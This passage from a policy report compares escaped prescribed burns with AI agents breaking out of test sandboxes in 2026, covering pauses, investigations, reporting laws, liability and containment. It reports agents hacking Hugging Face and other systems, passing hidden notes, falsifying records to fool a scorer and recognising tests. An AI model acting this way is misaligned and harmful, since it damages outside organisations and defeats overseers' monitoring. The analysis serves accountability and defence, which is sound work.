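After that, the lessons mostly got lost. Some people had never seen the report on a burn they had worked on. Others wanted to read about an escape in another region but didn't know whether the report was available. Participants saw little sign that anyone tracked whether units had adopted the recommendations or whether the recommendations helped. Crews wanted something closer to experience, such as a simulation or a sand-table exercise that put them in the position of the burn team.

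The workshops are limited evidence because participants volunteered, first come, first served, and described what they believed they had learned, which no one compared with escape rates. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. The U.S. Forest Service's *Southern Region Prescribed Fire Review* (2012) found that local units were learning from bad outcomes and near misses, but that the lessons often stayed within the unit. The 2022 national review found nearly the same thing.

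Escapes seldom change practice unless they are large disasters. Workshop participants named Cerro Grande, a planned burn that escaped in New Mexico in 2000 and destroyed hundreds of homes in Los Alamos, as one of the few events that had identifiably changed practice. An agency that changes mainly after disasters learns little from its small escapes, which do much less damage.

Some lessons do reach the field by other routes. NWCG prints them in boxes throughout its planning standard, but says planners don't have to address them. The annual safety refresher at least reaches people who would never open a long report. It includes NWCG's half-hour module *Observations from Recent Prescribed Fire Reviews*, which has a 13-minute video on what recent escapes had in common.

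An AI laboratory could avoid the worst of this by giving each recommendation a named owner and a deadline, and by having someone else check the result. For a technical fix, the checker could rerun the test that failed.

### The 2022 pause in burning

Moore stopped all prescribed burning on national forests on 20 May 2022, for a planned 90 days. The review that ended the pause came out on 8 September, 111 days after the pause began.

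The review team set seven conditions for restarting. Most were the changes to plans and ignition decisions that the Forest Service made that September, but two dealt with learning. Before a unit could resume, its forest supervisor had to go over the findings with every employee involved in prescribed fire and certify that this had been done. Moore also had to appoint a national contact to oversee the changes and report on progress. These two conditions address complaints from the 2011 workshops that staff never saw reports and that nobody tracked recommendations, although a signed certificate shows only that a meeting took place.

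The pause also prevented some prescribed burns. If the Forest Service spread its usual 4,500 burns and 1.3 million acres evenly over the year, a 111-day pause would have prevented roughly 1,400 burns covering 400,000 acres. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because summer is a poor season for prescribed burning in most of the country. Some units may also have missed good days in the autumn while they worked to meet the conditions.

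Dether and Black warned in 2006 that agencies often suspend burning after an escape, and that this limits their ability to reduce fuel. Every suspension leaves more fuel for the next wildfire and a longer backlog for staff, like the one at Las Dispensas. A pause therefore makes most sense when it is short, when it has clear conditions for ending, and when meeting those conditions changes how people work. The 2022 pause did fairly well on at least the first two.

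### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first pause, after the Artifactory outage of 4 July, was too short to be much use. The company approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight. In effect, OpenAI required only that the server be repaired, and nobody had to explain why agents had attacked it.

The second pause was broader. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (18 August 2026), it was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI did so because of the Hugging Face attack and because it had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy committed it to pause development. Astra had not taken part in the attack.

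OpenAI's pause covered only reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding desired behavior, and only for the latest models it meant to release, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. During those two weeks, the company attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI then kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved.

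Restarting with small runs is sensible and resembles a test fire. But OpenAI decided for itself when the conditions were met. So did Anthropic, which stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and resumed them under new rules. The Forest Service also decided for itself in 2022, although it included state foresters and other outsiders in the review.

Pausing tests is also risky, because developers continue to use models whose abilities nobody is measuring. So a laboratory that stops its dangerous capability tests should probably also slow the training and internal use of the models it can no longer test.

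### The outside investigation at OpenAI

METR and Redwood's investigation came closer than most fire reviews to having the independent team that NWCG recommends. None of its three investigators worked for OpenAI, and they took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. The Las Dispensas review was internal. Moore asked for team members from headquarters, the Southwestern Region and other regions, and wanted a draft within 14 days.

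The fire reviewers had a much wider remit, however.

| | Las Dispensas review | Investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first planning in the early 2000s to the declaration | 26 June to 13 July 2026 |
| Did staff follow the organisation's rules? | Covered | Not covered |
| Did the safeguards work? | Covered | Not covered |
| What should change? | Recommendations on planning, training and staffing | Not covered |
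| Control over the published text | The agency published its own review | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data. Their first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, selected by a simpler rule that included nearly every agent on the main message board. They checked the larger set by picking 100 messages at random and tracing who wrote them, and estimated that its agents were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. The second and third visits substantially changed the report, so a two-day investigation would have given the public a poorer account.

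The main criticism concerns what OpenAI left out of the agreement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed the narrow dates, which it gave as 7 to 13 July. They actually began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded most of the early signs reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), as well as the attack on OpenAI's own computers on 19 July. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but not why staff had failed to stop them, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that failure.

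OpenAI's right to redact is a smaller concern. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had more than a hundred, and removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators could still describe the terms of the agreement, and they stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but it would have been awkward for the investigators to make it if it were false.

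The investigators reported several limits on their review. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes that they missed for some time. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators weren't confident that they would have noticed if Sol had lied to them. They also couldn't run the research model themselves.

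METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and treating one harshly might discourage others from inviting investigators in. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that this pressure, which has no technical fix, affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A fire reviewer who has to work with the same district next season may feel similar pressure, but a federal agency can't avoid a review by declining to invite reviewers.

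METR had set out a fuller kind of investigation the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. Besides reconstructing the agents' actions and reasoning, investigators would ask three further questions:

- Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern?
- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How did training produce the behaviour, and how could developers correct it?

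The agreement left out all three. The third matters most for a restart, because a laboratory that repairs its sandbox without correcting the training will test agents with the same tendencies. Even METR's fuller list is mostly about the models, so a complete review would also need the fire agencies' questions about plans, approvals and staff.

### Assessors who are already on site

Both companies have since given outsiders access before anything goes wrong. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can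 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor who was inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message boards weeks before the attack. The summer's investigators mostly couldn't examine those weeks. What an assessor hears depends on the agreed scope, however, and on whether staff mention small problems to a visitor. Long-term access could also increase the pressure to keep a good relationship with the company. It would help if the agreement gave assessors an automatic right to investigate any escape, so that they didn't have to negotiate terms during one.

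### A shared library and a duty to report

The Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center keeps a public but incomplete library of escape reviews from many agencies. The *2012 Escaped Prescribed Fire Review Summary* covers seven reviews that the centre received for a year with 16,626 burns, but notices from agencies and the press pointed to other escapes. NWCG says only that an agency's fuels lead "should" send the centre a copy of the review. Near misses are even harder to collect. One task of the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *FWS Escaped RX Fire National Review 2006* (2006) was to decide whether the service needed to start gathering them.

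Even so, a burn boss in Oregon can read about a mistake made in New Mexico. AI evaluators have no similar library of reports and learn about one another's escapes mainly from company announcements, like the one that prompted Anthropic to search its old tests.

State laws only partly fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. It doesn't exempt internal testing, but it sets a high threshold. Of the four kinds of incident the law covers as enacted, one is death or injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights, and another is death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over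 $1 billion in damage.

The remaining kind, which is the most relevant to an escape, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count. The July attack might qualify, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception and the agents tried to falsify their records. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer, so OpenAI could argue that they weren't deceiving the company. Anthropic's break-ins would probably not qualify, since Claude didn't hide what it was doing and nobody was hurt.

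New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also covers only critical safety incidents, so the shorter deadline doesn't help if an escape falls below that threshold.

Fire agencies use a lower threshold, so even the quarter-acre Four Mile escape required a review. A similar rule for AI would require a report whenever an agent under test acts on a system outside the test, even if it does no harm. That would produce many minor reports, but a one-page form would be enough for most of them. Other laboratories could then use the reports to check their own tests for the same faults before one causes a serious escape.

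## Who pays and who answers for the damage

Who pays for an escaped burn depends mainly on who lit it. After two large federal burns escaped in New Mexico, Congress passed special laws to compensate the victims. Private burners answer to state courts, under rules that vary by state. No comparable law covers people harmed by an escaped AI test, so they depend on general law and on what the laboratory chooses to do for them.

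### Federal compensation laws

The National Park Service lit the burn that became the Cerro Grande fire in May 2000. Two months later, Congress passed the Cerro Grande Fire Assistance Act and set aside an initial $455 million for claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which usually handles disaster relief, ran the claims office.

Congress followed the same model in September 2022 with the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act. Under both laws, claimants must show that the fire caused their loss and how much they lost, but they don't have to prove negligence. Those who accept a final payment give up the right to sue the government over the same loss.

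The 2022 law provided $2.5 billion, and Congress later raised the total to $5.45 billion. By 23 June 2026, FEMA had paid more than $3.51 billion on about 24,500 claims, according to an agency statement in Los Alamos Daily Post's *FEMA Provides Over $3.5 Billion To Survivors* (2026). That is 64 per cent of the total and averages about $143,000 per claim. The Albuquerque Journal put the cost of fighting the fire at more than $248 million by June 2022, so Congress has set aside about 22 times as much for the damage.

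FEMA says it has worked with urgency, but many claimants disagree. *Not every loss from the Hermit's Peak Fire fits on a receipt* (Colón, 2026) sets out their complaints that cases sit for months without answers, that rules change while claims are pending, and that FEMA has consistently missed the deadlines Congress set. Brian Colón, a former state auditor, has a stake in the outcome because his law firm represents thousands of claimants. The claims office's third director went on administrative leave earlier in 2026 amid allegations that Colón doesn't specify.

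The biggest dispute is over what counts as a loss. FEMA has argued that the law covers only financial losses, such as a house, a fence or a medical bill. Under that reading, a family that spent months moving between temporary homes would receive nothing for the distress. A federal judge has ruled against FEMA on this question twice, and FEMA has appealed both rulings.

The state of New Mexico has made its own claim, suing FEMA in September 2026 for more than $61 million (Jones, 2026, *New Mexico wants FEMA to pay for years of wildfire recovery costs*). The money would pay for the National Guard's flood control and debris removal on the burned land, which the state expects to continue for years.

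Colón also objects that one federal agency caused the disaster and another decides what the government owes for it. That is a fair criticism of the design, since FEMA's reading of the law determines how much the government spends. But claimants have received billions of dollars without proving fault, and an ordinary lawsuit might have won them nothing.

### Why suing the government is difficult

People can normally sue the United States for carelessness only under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. They must first file a claim with the agency, and can go to court if the agency denies it or takes more than six months to decide. They have to prove fault, because the Supreme Court has held that the act doesn't allow strict liability, which makes someone pay for damage however careful they were.

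The main obstacle is the act's exception for "discretionary functions". Courts first ask whether a statute, regulation or policy required the employee to do something specific. If it did and the employee didn't do it, the exception doesn't apply. If the employee had a choice, courts ask whether that kind of choice involves weighing public policy concerns, such as safety against cost. If so, the government is immune even if the employee chose badly, because the exception applies "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

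Much of a prescribed burn consists of judgements about risk and resources. At Las Dispensas, the government could have argued that choosing the unit, sizing the crew and deciding to burn in a dry spring were all such judgements. It could also have cited the U.S. Forest Service's finding that every element of the plan was consistent with policy. Claimants would have had a better chance arguing that the crew missed specific requirements, such as the half-hourly weather readings. They would then have had to prove that the missing readings caused the fire to escape, which is doubtful because the instrument was so inaccurate.

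The exception also gives agencies a reason to avoid firm rules, even though vaguer wording is worse for safety. A planner who writes "the crew must stop at 15 per cent humidity" creates a duty that a claimant can enforce, while one who writes "consider stopping" probably doesn't.

Congress can pass a special law when these rules would leave thousands of people with nothing, but a rancher who loses a barn to a small escaped burn can't count on one.

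### State rules for private burners

Private landowners don't have the federal government's immunity. If their fire escapes, what a neighbour has to prove depends on the state:

- **Strict liability:** the neighbour has to prove only that the fire caused the damage. A handful of states use this rule.
- **Simple negligence:** the neighbour must also prove that the burner failed to take reasonable care. This is the most common rule.
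- **Gross negligence:** the neighbour must prove extreme carelessness, well beyond an ordinary mistake. Florida and Georgia are among the states that use this rule for burns that meet certain conditions.

Those conditions often include certification. In Florida, for example, the gross negligence rule protects a burner only if a certified burn manager is on site with a written prescription and the state has authorised the burn. The state in effect offers lighter liability in exchange for training and planning. Neighbours bear part of the cost, because a burner who meets these conditions owes them nothing if an ordinary mistake burns their fence.

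California divides the risk differently. Since 2022, the state has been able to recover its firefighting costs from a qualifying burn only if the burner was grossly negligent, but neighbours can still sue for ordinary negligence. Burners had trouble finding affordable insurance against such suits, so in 2023 the state opened a $20 million claims fund. It covers up to $2 million in losses from a burn led by a certified burn boss or by a cultural practitioner, who burns according to Indigenous tradition.

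The fund could pay ten claims at the $2 million limit. That limit suits the usual small escape, but it would have covered less than 0.05% of what Congress appropriated for Hermits Peak.

### What the rules do to burning and escapes

Two studies bear on whether liability makes burners more careful or just makes them burn less.

In *Liability, Regulation, and Endogenous Risk* (2008), the economist Jonathan Yoder compared escaped burns across American states and over time. Private land in states with stricter liability and regulation tended to have fewer and less severe escapes. Yoder found no such pattern on federal land, where state liability rules don't bind the managing agency. If wetter weather or better firefighters explained the difference on private land, federal land in the strict states should have had fewer escapes too.

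*Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) compares burning in neighbouring counties that have different legal rules but should have similar vegetation and weather. Private landowners burned significantly more land in counties with a gross negligence rule than in counties with a simple negligence rule. Regulatory requirements beyond having a permit made no detectable difference.

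Together, the studies suggest that stricter liability reduces both escapes and burning. They don't show how much of the fall in escapes comes from greater care, since less burning should mean fewer escapes even if nobody becomes more careful. In the county study, the popularity of burning could also have influenced the laws, because states where burning is already popular may be more likely to pass laws that protect it.

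If the county comparison is right, the prospect of paying damages does more than paperwork to discourage landowners from burning. This is encouraging for AI evaluators because it suggests that a pre-test checklist might reduce testing only slightly, although a laboratory is very different from a ranch.

### When a burn boss is arrested

Paying for the damage doesn't settle whether anyone should be held personally responsible. Federal employees generally can't be sued for damage they cause in the course of their work, because the law makes the United States the defendant instead. They can still be disciplined or criminally charged.

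On 19 October 2022, a Forest Service burn in Grant County, Oregon, crossed onto a family's ranch and burned about 20 acres. The county sheriff arrested the burn boss, Rick Snodgrass, that day. In February 2024, a grand jury indicted Snodgrass for reckless burning, a misdemeanour. Such cases are harder for state prosecutors because federal officers are immune from state charges if federal law authorised what they did and they reasonably believed it was necessary.

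The arrest of the burn boss had few precedents and alarmed people who run burns. The burn boss directs the effort to contain an escaping fire, so even a justified arrest could wait until someone else has taken command.

No comparable action followed Las Dispensas, which burned thousands of times as much land. The Office of the Governor of New Mexico had complained about this, and the Albuquerque Journal noted that the review didn't mention whether anyone had been disciplined. Agencies usually keep personnel matters private, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody was, but it left residents unable to tell.

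Punishing the Las Dispensas burn boss would have been hard to justify, because the worst mistakes were in a plan that several people had signed. Punishment would also have made the next crew less willing to talk to reviewers. A better way to hold people to account would have been to state publicly who was responsible for each failed approval and whether that person could still approve burns.

### What the laboratories did for affected outsiders

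The organisations that AI agents entered in 2026 mostly received information and technical help. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation. It also reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog, helped reproduce them, and checked that the patches worked. It preserved copies of the stolen credentials and attack code that agents had kept on a storage service as evidence, then removed the public copies. The part of its technical report that covers the response mentions no payments.

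Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. This was a public request, not a lawsuit, and OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The METR and Redwood investigation later met part of the request for records, but didn't give the records to other researchers.

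Hugging Face's direct losses were probably mostly staff time, rebuilt machines and replaced credentials. Delangue's request for $100 million was closer to asking OpenAI to pay for the wider risk it had exposed than to asking it to cover those losses.

Anthropic helped mainly by notifying the affected organisations. This was valuable even without payment, because people can't claim for damage they don't know about.

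Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database without permission, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The fund and three other nonprofits filed the complaint in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court order to change the companies' conduct, not damages for the organisations the agents entered.

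### California's suit against OpenAI

Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggested in August that the company that built rogue agents would probably be liable for them. California is now testing a version of that idea. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

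The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* has two legal bases. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, while knowing that its safeguards were inadequate. The other is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community at large. The state argues that OpenAI's testing threatens any computer connected to the internet.

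Much of the complaint argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", not a case of AI systems running amok, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack.

OpenAI's timeline supports the last allegation fairly well, since staff had seen the agents' message board in May and again on 27 June. The complaint is less accurate when it says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert led it to contact Hugging Face, though it needed Hugging Face's information to confirm the connection.

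The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The opening pages don't define a loss of control or give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate a rate from that figure. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

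Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

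The reply is somewhat persuasive as a complaint about fairness, because Anthropic's agents also broke into real systems. It is weaker as a legal defence, because a whole industry can be careless. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported that Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproved.

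Even if California wins, the penalties wouldn't automatically go to Hugging Face or anyone else the agents harmed. Those victims would have to bring their own claims or reach a settlement.

The suit may also affect what laboratories are willing to promise. With no public standard for containment, the state relies partly on OpenAI's own policies and statements. A laboratory that promises little is harder to sue on that basis, much as a federal agency is harder to sue when its burn rules are vague.

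### A tester who bears part of the loss

Suppose a test has a 1 per cent chance of an escape that would cost outsiders $50 million, an expected loss of $500,000. A second sandbox and round-the-clock staff would cost $200,000 and cut the chance of escape to 0.2 per cent, which lowers the expected loss to $100,000. These precautions are worthwhile because they prevent $400,000 of expected damage, twice what they cost.

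Now suppose the tester expects to pay for only 30 per cent of the damage, because some victims never notice the break-in and others can't prove what it cost them. The precaution then saves the tester 30 per cent of $400,000, or $120,000. That is less than the precaution costs, so a tester that considers only its own finances will skip it. The precaution makes financial sense only if the tester expects to pay for at least half the damage.

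Making the tester pay for everything creates a different problem if other people get most of the benefit from the test. Say the results are worth $250,000 to the tester and $750,000 to everyone else, who learn what the model can do. The table compares four rules. In the last three, every victim comes forward and the courts make no mistakes.

| Rule | Does the tester take the precaution? | Tester's expected cost | Does the test happen? | Who bears the remaining expected loss? |
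|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester pays 30% of damage | No | $150,000 | Yes | Outsiders, $350,000 |
| Strict liability for all damage | It would if it ran the test | $300,000 | No, because it is worth only $250,000 to the tester | Nobody |
| Negligence, with the precaution as the standard | Yes | $200,000 | Yes | Outsiders, $100,000 |
| The same negligence rule, plus a public fund for victims | Yes | $200,000 | Yes | The fund, $100,000 |

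Under strict liability, the public loses a test worth $1 million that would have cost $300,000 in precautions and expected damage. The county study of burning suggests that the fear of liability discouraging such tests is realistic.

Negligence does better in the table only because every victim in it comes forward. If just 30 per cent did, a careless tester would again expect to pay $150,000 and would skip the $200,000 precaution. So whichever rule applies, it matters a great deal that outsiders find out what happened to them.

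### Strict liability for tests with reduced safeguards

American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The activity has to carry a serious risk even when people take reasonable care, and it can't be something most people do. Tests of a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards arguably meet both conditions. The laboratory chooses the model, the safeguards and the sandbox, while an outsider like Hugging Face has no say and often no warning. Strict liability would also spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory that controls all the records.

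The doctrine mainly covers physical harm, but the harm from escaped agents has so far mostly been stolen data and extra work. A legislature would probably have to extend the doctrine to cover these.

The concern that liability would discourage tests is more serious, though it depends on who runs them. A large developer needs to know what its models can do before it sells them, so its tests are worth far more to it than the $250,000 in the example. A nonprofit or a small security firm has less to gain, and one escape could bankrupt it. A strict liability law could therefore place the cost on the developer that supplied the model, even when someone else ran the test, unless the tester had broken agreed rules.

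If strict liability covered only tests, a laboratory could lower its legal risk by using a model internally without testing it. Landowners have a similar incentive not to burn when they can be liable for an escaped burn but not for a wildfire that their overgrown land made worse. Extending strict liability to damage from agents in internal use would remove most of the laboratory's incentive to skip tests.

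### Negligence judged against a published standard

A negligence rule protects a tester who took proper care, so it discourages testing less than strict liability would. With a published standard, testers would know in advance what proper care means, and courts could judge them against something firmer than a laboratory's own promises. Anthropic's August rules for testing partners could be a starting point, since they cover internet access, escape trials and live monitoring. Florida's law offers a model for encouraging compliance, because it reduces burners' liability only when they meet set conditions.

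The Las Dispensas burn is a warning against making compliance with a national standard a full defence, because a court that did so would have left the victims with nothing. AI standards would also go out of date faster than burn standards, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with its approval of internet access. Courts could treat compliance as evidence of care rather than proof of it, and the standard could require testers to check its assumptions against each new model. That would make the legal protection less certain, so it would do less to encourage testing.

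A rule that made testers liable only for gross negligence would give them more certainty, but it suits burning better than AI tests. A burn's neighbours may benefit from a lower wildfire risk, but an organisation that happens to share its name with a test's fictional target gets no particular benefit in return for giving up its claim.

### Insurance and a compensation fund

Compulsory insurance would make sure even a small tester could pay for the damage. An insurer might also require a closed network or a working shutdown before covering a test, which would give someone outside the laboratory a financial reason to check these precautions.

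Insurers would struggle to set a price, though. If each incident cost outsiders $1 million, the expected loss per run would be about $82,000 at the British institute's rate of 10 runs in 122, and about $43 at Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006. The two rates aren't comparable, so an insurer would have little basis for choosing a figure in between. Many claims could also arrive at once, because laboratories reuse the same model and sandbox across thousands of runs. Early policies would probably need low limits, with the developer paying anything above them.

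A compensation fund could pay victims quickly, without anyone having to establish who was at fault. That would help most with small losses, where a lawsuit costs more than the victim could recover. Developers could pay into the fund according to how many high-risk tests they run, so that the public wouldn't have to finance it.

A compensation fund weakens the incentive to be careful if every laboratory pays in the same amount whatever its record. The fund could reduce this problem by recovering what it pays out from any laboratory that broke the published standard. The Hermits Peak claims office shows that a fund can disappoint claimants even when it has billions of dollars. A law creating a fund for AI should specify which losses count, including staff time and stolen data, and have someone independent of both the laboratories and the fund decide disputes.

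For the moment, the combination with the fewest drawbacks is probably a fund for modest losses, strict liability for developers up to a fixed limit, and liability only for negligence above it. Victims of a small escape would be paid without a long court case, and a careful tester would know the most it could owe. The limit would have to be high enough to make precautions worth buying. In the example, a limit of $2 million, like California's for burns, would cover only 4 per cent of a $50 million loss, so the tester would have little reason to pay for the second sandbox unless a court was likely to find it negligent.

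## What changes when the hazard is an AI agent

Fire crosses a control line when an ember happens to land in something dry, and the number of earlier embers that went out on bare soil makes no difference. An agent with a goal may deliberately look for a weak point, tell other agents where it is and alter the records people use to monitor it, as agents did in OpenAI's July test. Fire practices that depend on how the hazard behaves are therefore less effective for agents than practices that assign responsibilities to people.

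### A hazard that searches

Sharing discoveries can greatly increase the risk. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a chain of *k* steps that an agent must complete in order. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with a small probability *p*, and the agent has *B* attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is about *B* × *p*ᵏ. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about (*B* × *p*)ᵏ ÷ *k*!, where *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1.

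With three steps and 100 attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the first formula gives a probability of about one in ten million and the second about one in 6,000, even though the barriers are equally strong in both cases.

A clean test record therefore means little until evaluators know whether a failure erases the agent's progress. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent fails all ten trials at each of four steps. If failures erase its progress, evaluators can be 97.5 per cent confident that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only 10 attempts.

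OpenAI's agents used the message board to preserve their progress, and later agents picked up materials left by earlier ones. Evaluators could lower this risk by wiping shared storage between runs and giving each agent its own login, even if they didn't strengthen any barrier.

Fixed barriers become least reliable when the hazard can search for a way through them. A fire line that holds in certain weather and fuel should hold again in the same conditions, but a sandbox that held last month's model may not hold a more capable one. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's response includes regularly having its own models attack its research environments. Barriers are still worth building, since a closed connection would have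 prevented Anthropic's break-ins.

Readings are also less reliable, because an agent could tamper with the instruments that monitor it. The hygrometer at Las Dispensas was wrong even without tampering. Evaluators can keep records outside the sandbox. They can also plant decoys that set off an alarm when an agent touches them, as OpenAI is doing.

A pilot run is a weaker guide than a test fire because an agent may recognise it as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The model labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests as tests, against about 5 per cent of real conversations. Recognising tests is a serious problem for predicting how a released product will behave, but it is less serious for a pilot because the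 main run will also look like a test.

The lessons about spare capacity, ownership and the authority to stop largely carry over to AI agents. A person on duty can end a run without knowing why an agent left its sandbox, and a named owner can search for stolen passwords afterward, just as one would search for embers. Spare capacity becomes more important because planners are less likely to have foreseen the route an agent takes. The main extra requirement is to keep the stop control and its credentials out of the agents' reach.

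### Predicting a fire and predicting an agent

Fire planners can estimate how fast a fire will spread, and they know roughly how wrong the estimate may be. Most of the models they use are equations fitted to observed fires, not full simulations of the physics. *Error associated with model predictions of wildland fire rate of spread* (Cruz and Alexander, 2015) compared 13 such models with 1,278 observations. The average error ranged from 20 to 310 per cent across 49 datasets, and predictions tended to be too slow in three-quarters of the datasets.

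In *Performance of operational fire spread models in California*, Cardil compared automatic predictions with the actual spread of 1,853 wildfires. The average error was 47 per cent, ranging from 26 per cent in shrubs to about 67 per cent in timber, where the models mostly predicted too little spread.

A planner can allow for errors like these. Cruz and Alexander suggest that an error of up to 35 per cent is a reasonable standard for a model. The Las Dispensas planners worked from a top speed of 22.8 chains an hour. If that figure was 35 per cent below the true speed, the fire would have moved at about 35 chains an hour, and the crew would have needed to build line correspondingly faster.

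The closest equivalent for AI is the forecasting method that Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the resulting rates to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

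The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For that model, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

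This method is useful for a chatbot but much less so for a hacking test. No large stock of ordinary conversations resembles a days-long attempt to break into a network, and the method mainly predicts one reply at a time. It can also miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

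Other methods aim at rare failures directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response, then extrapolates from the highest of those probabilities. Its forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as had been tested. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to limit the chance of a failure that earlier runs haven't revealed, with a bound that adapts as results come in. It leaves to future work groups of agents that influence one another, as the agents did in July.

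A spread model predicts how far and how fast a fire will go, but none of these methods does that for an escaped agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it tends to do, and advises relying more on the former when conditions are uncertain. Containment planners should therefore assume that an agent will use whatever ability it has, but they are running the test to find out what that ability is. They can start from the previous model's results and add a generous margin, though nobody has measured how large the margin should be.

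Evaluators can at least test for an escape that has already happened somewhere. Anthropic's checks before release missed the behaviour behind its incidents, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such exercises. It also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its production models attacked in the simulation, but a model it had deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating attacked in 38 per cent of runs.

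### What a clean record proves

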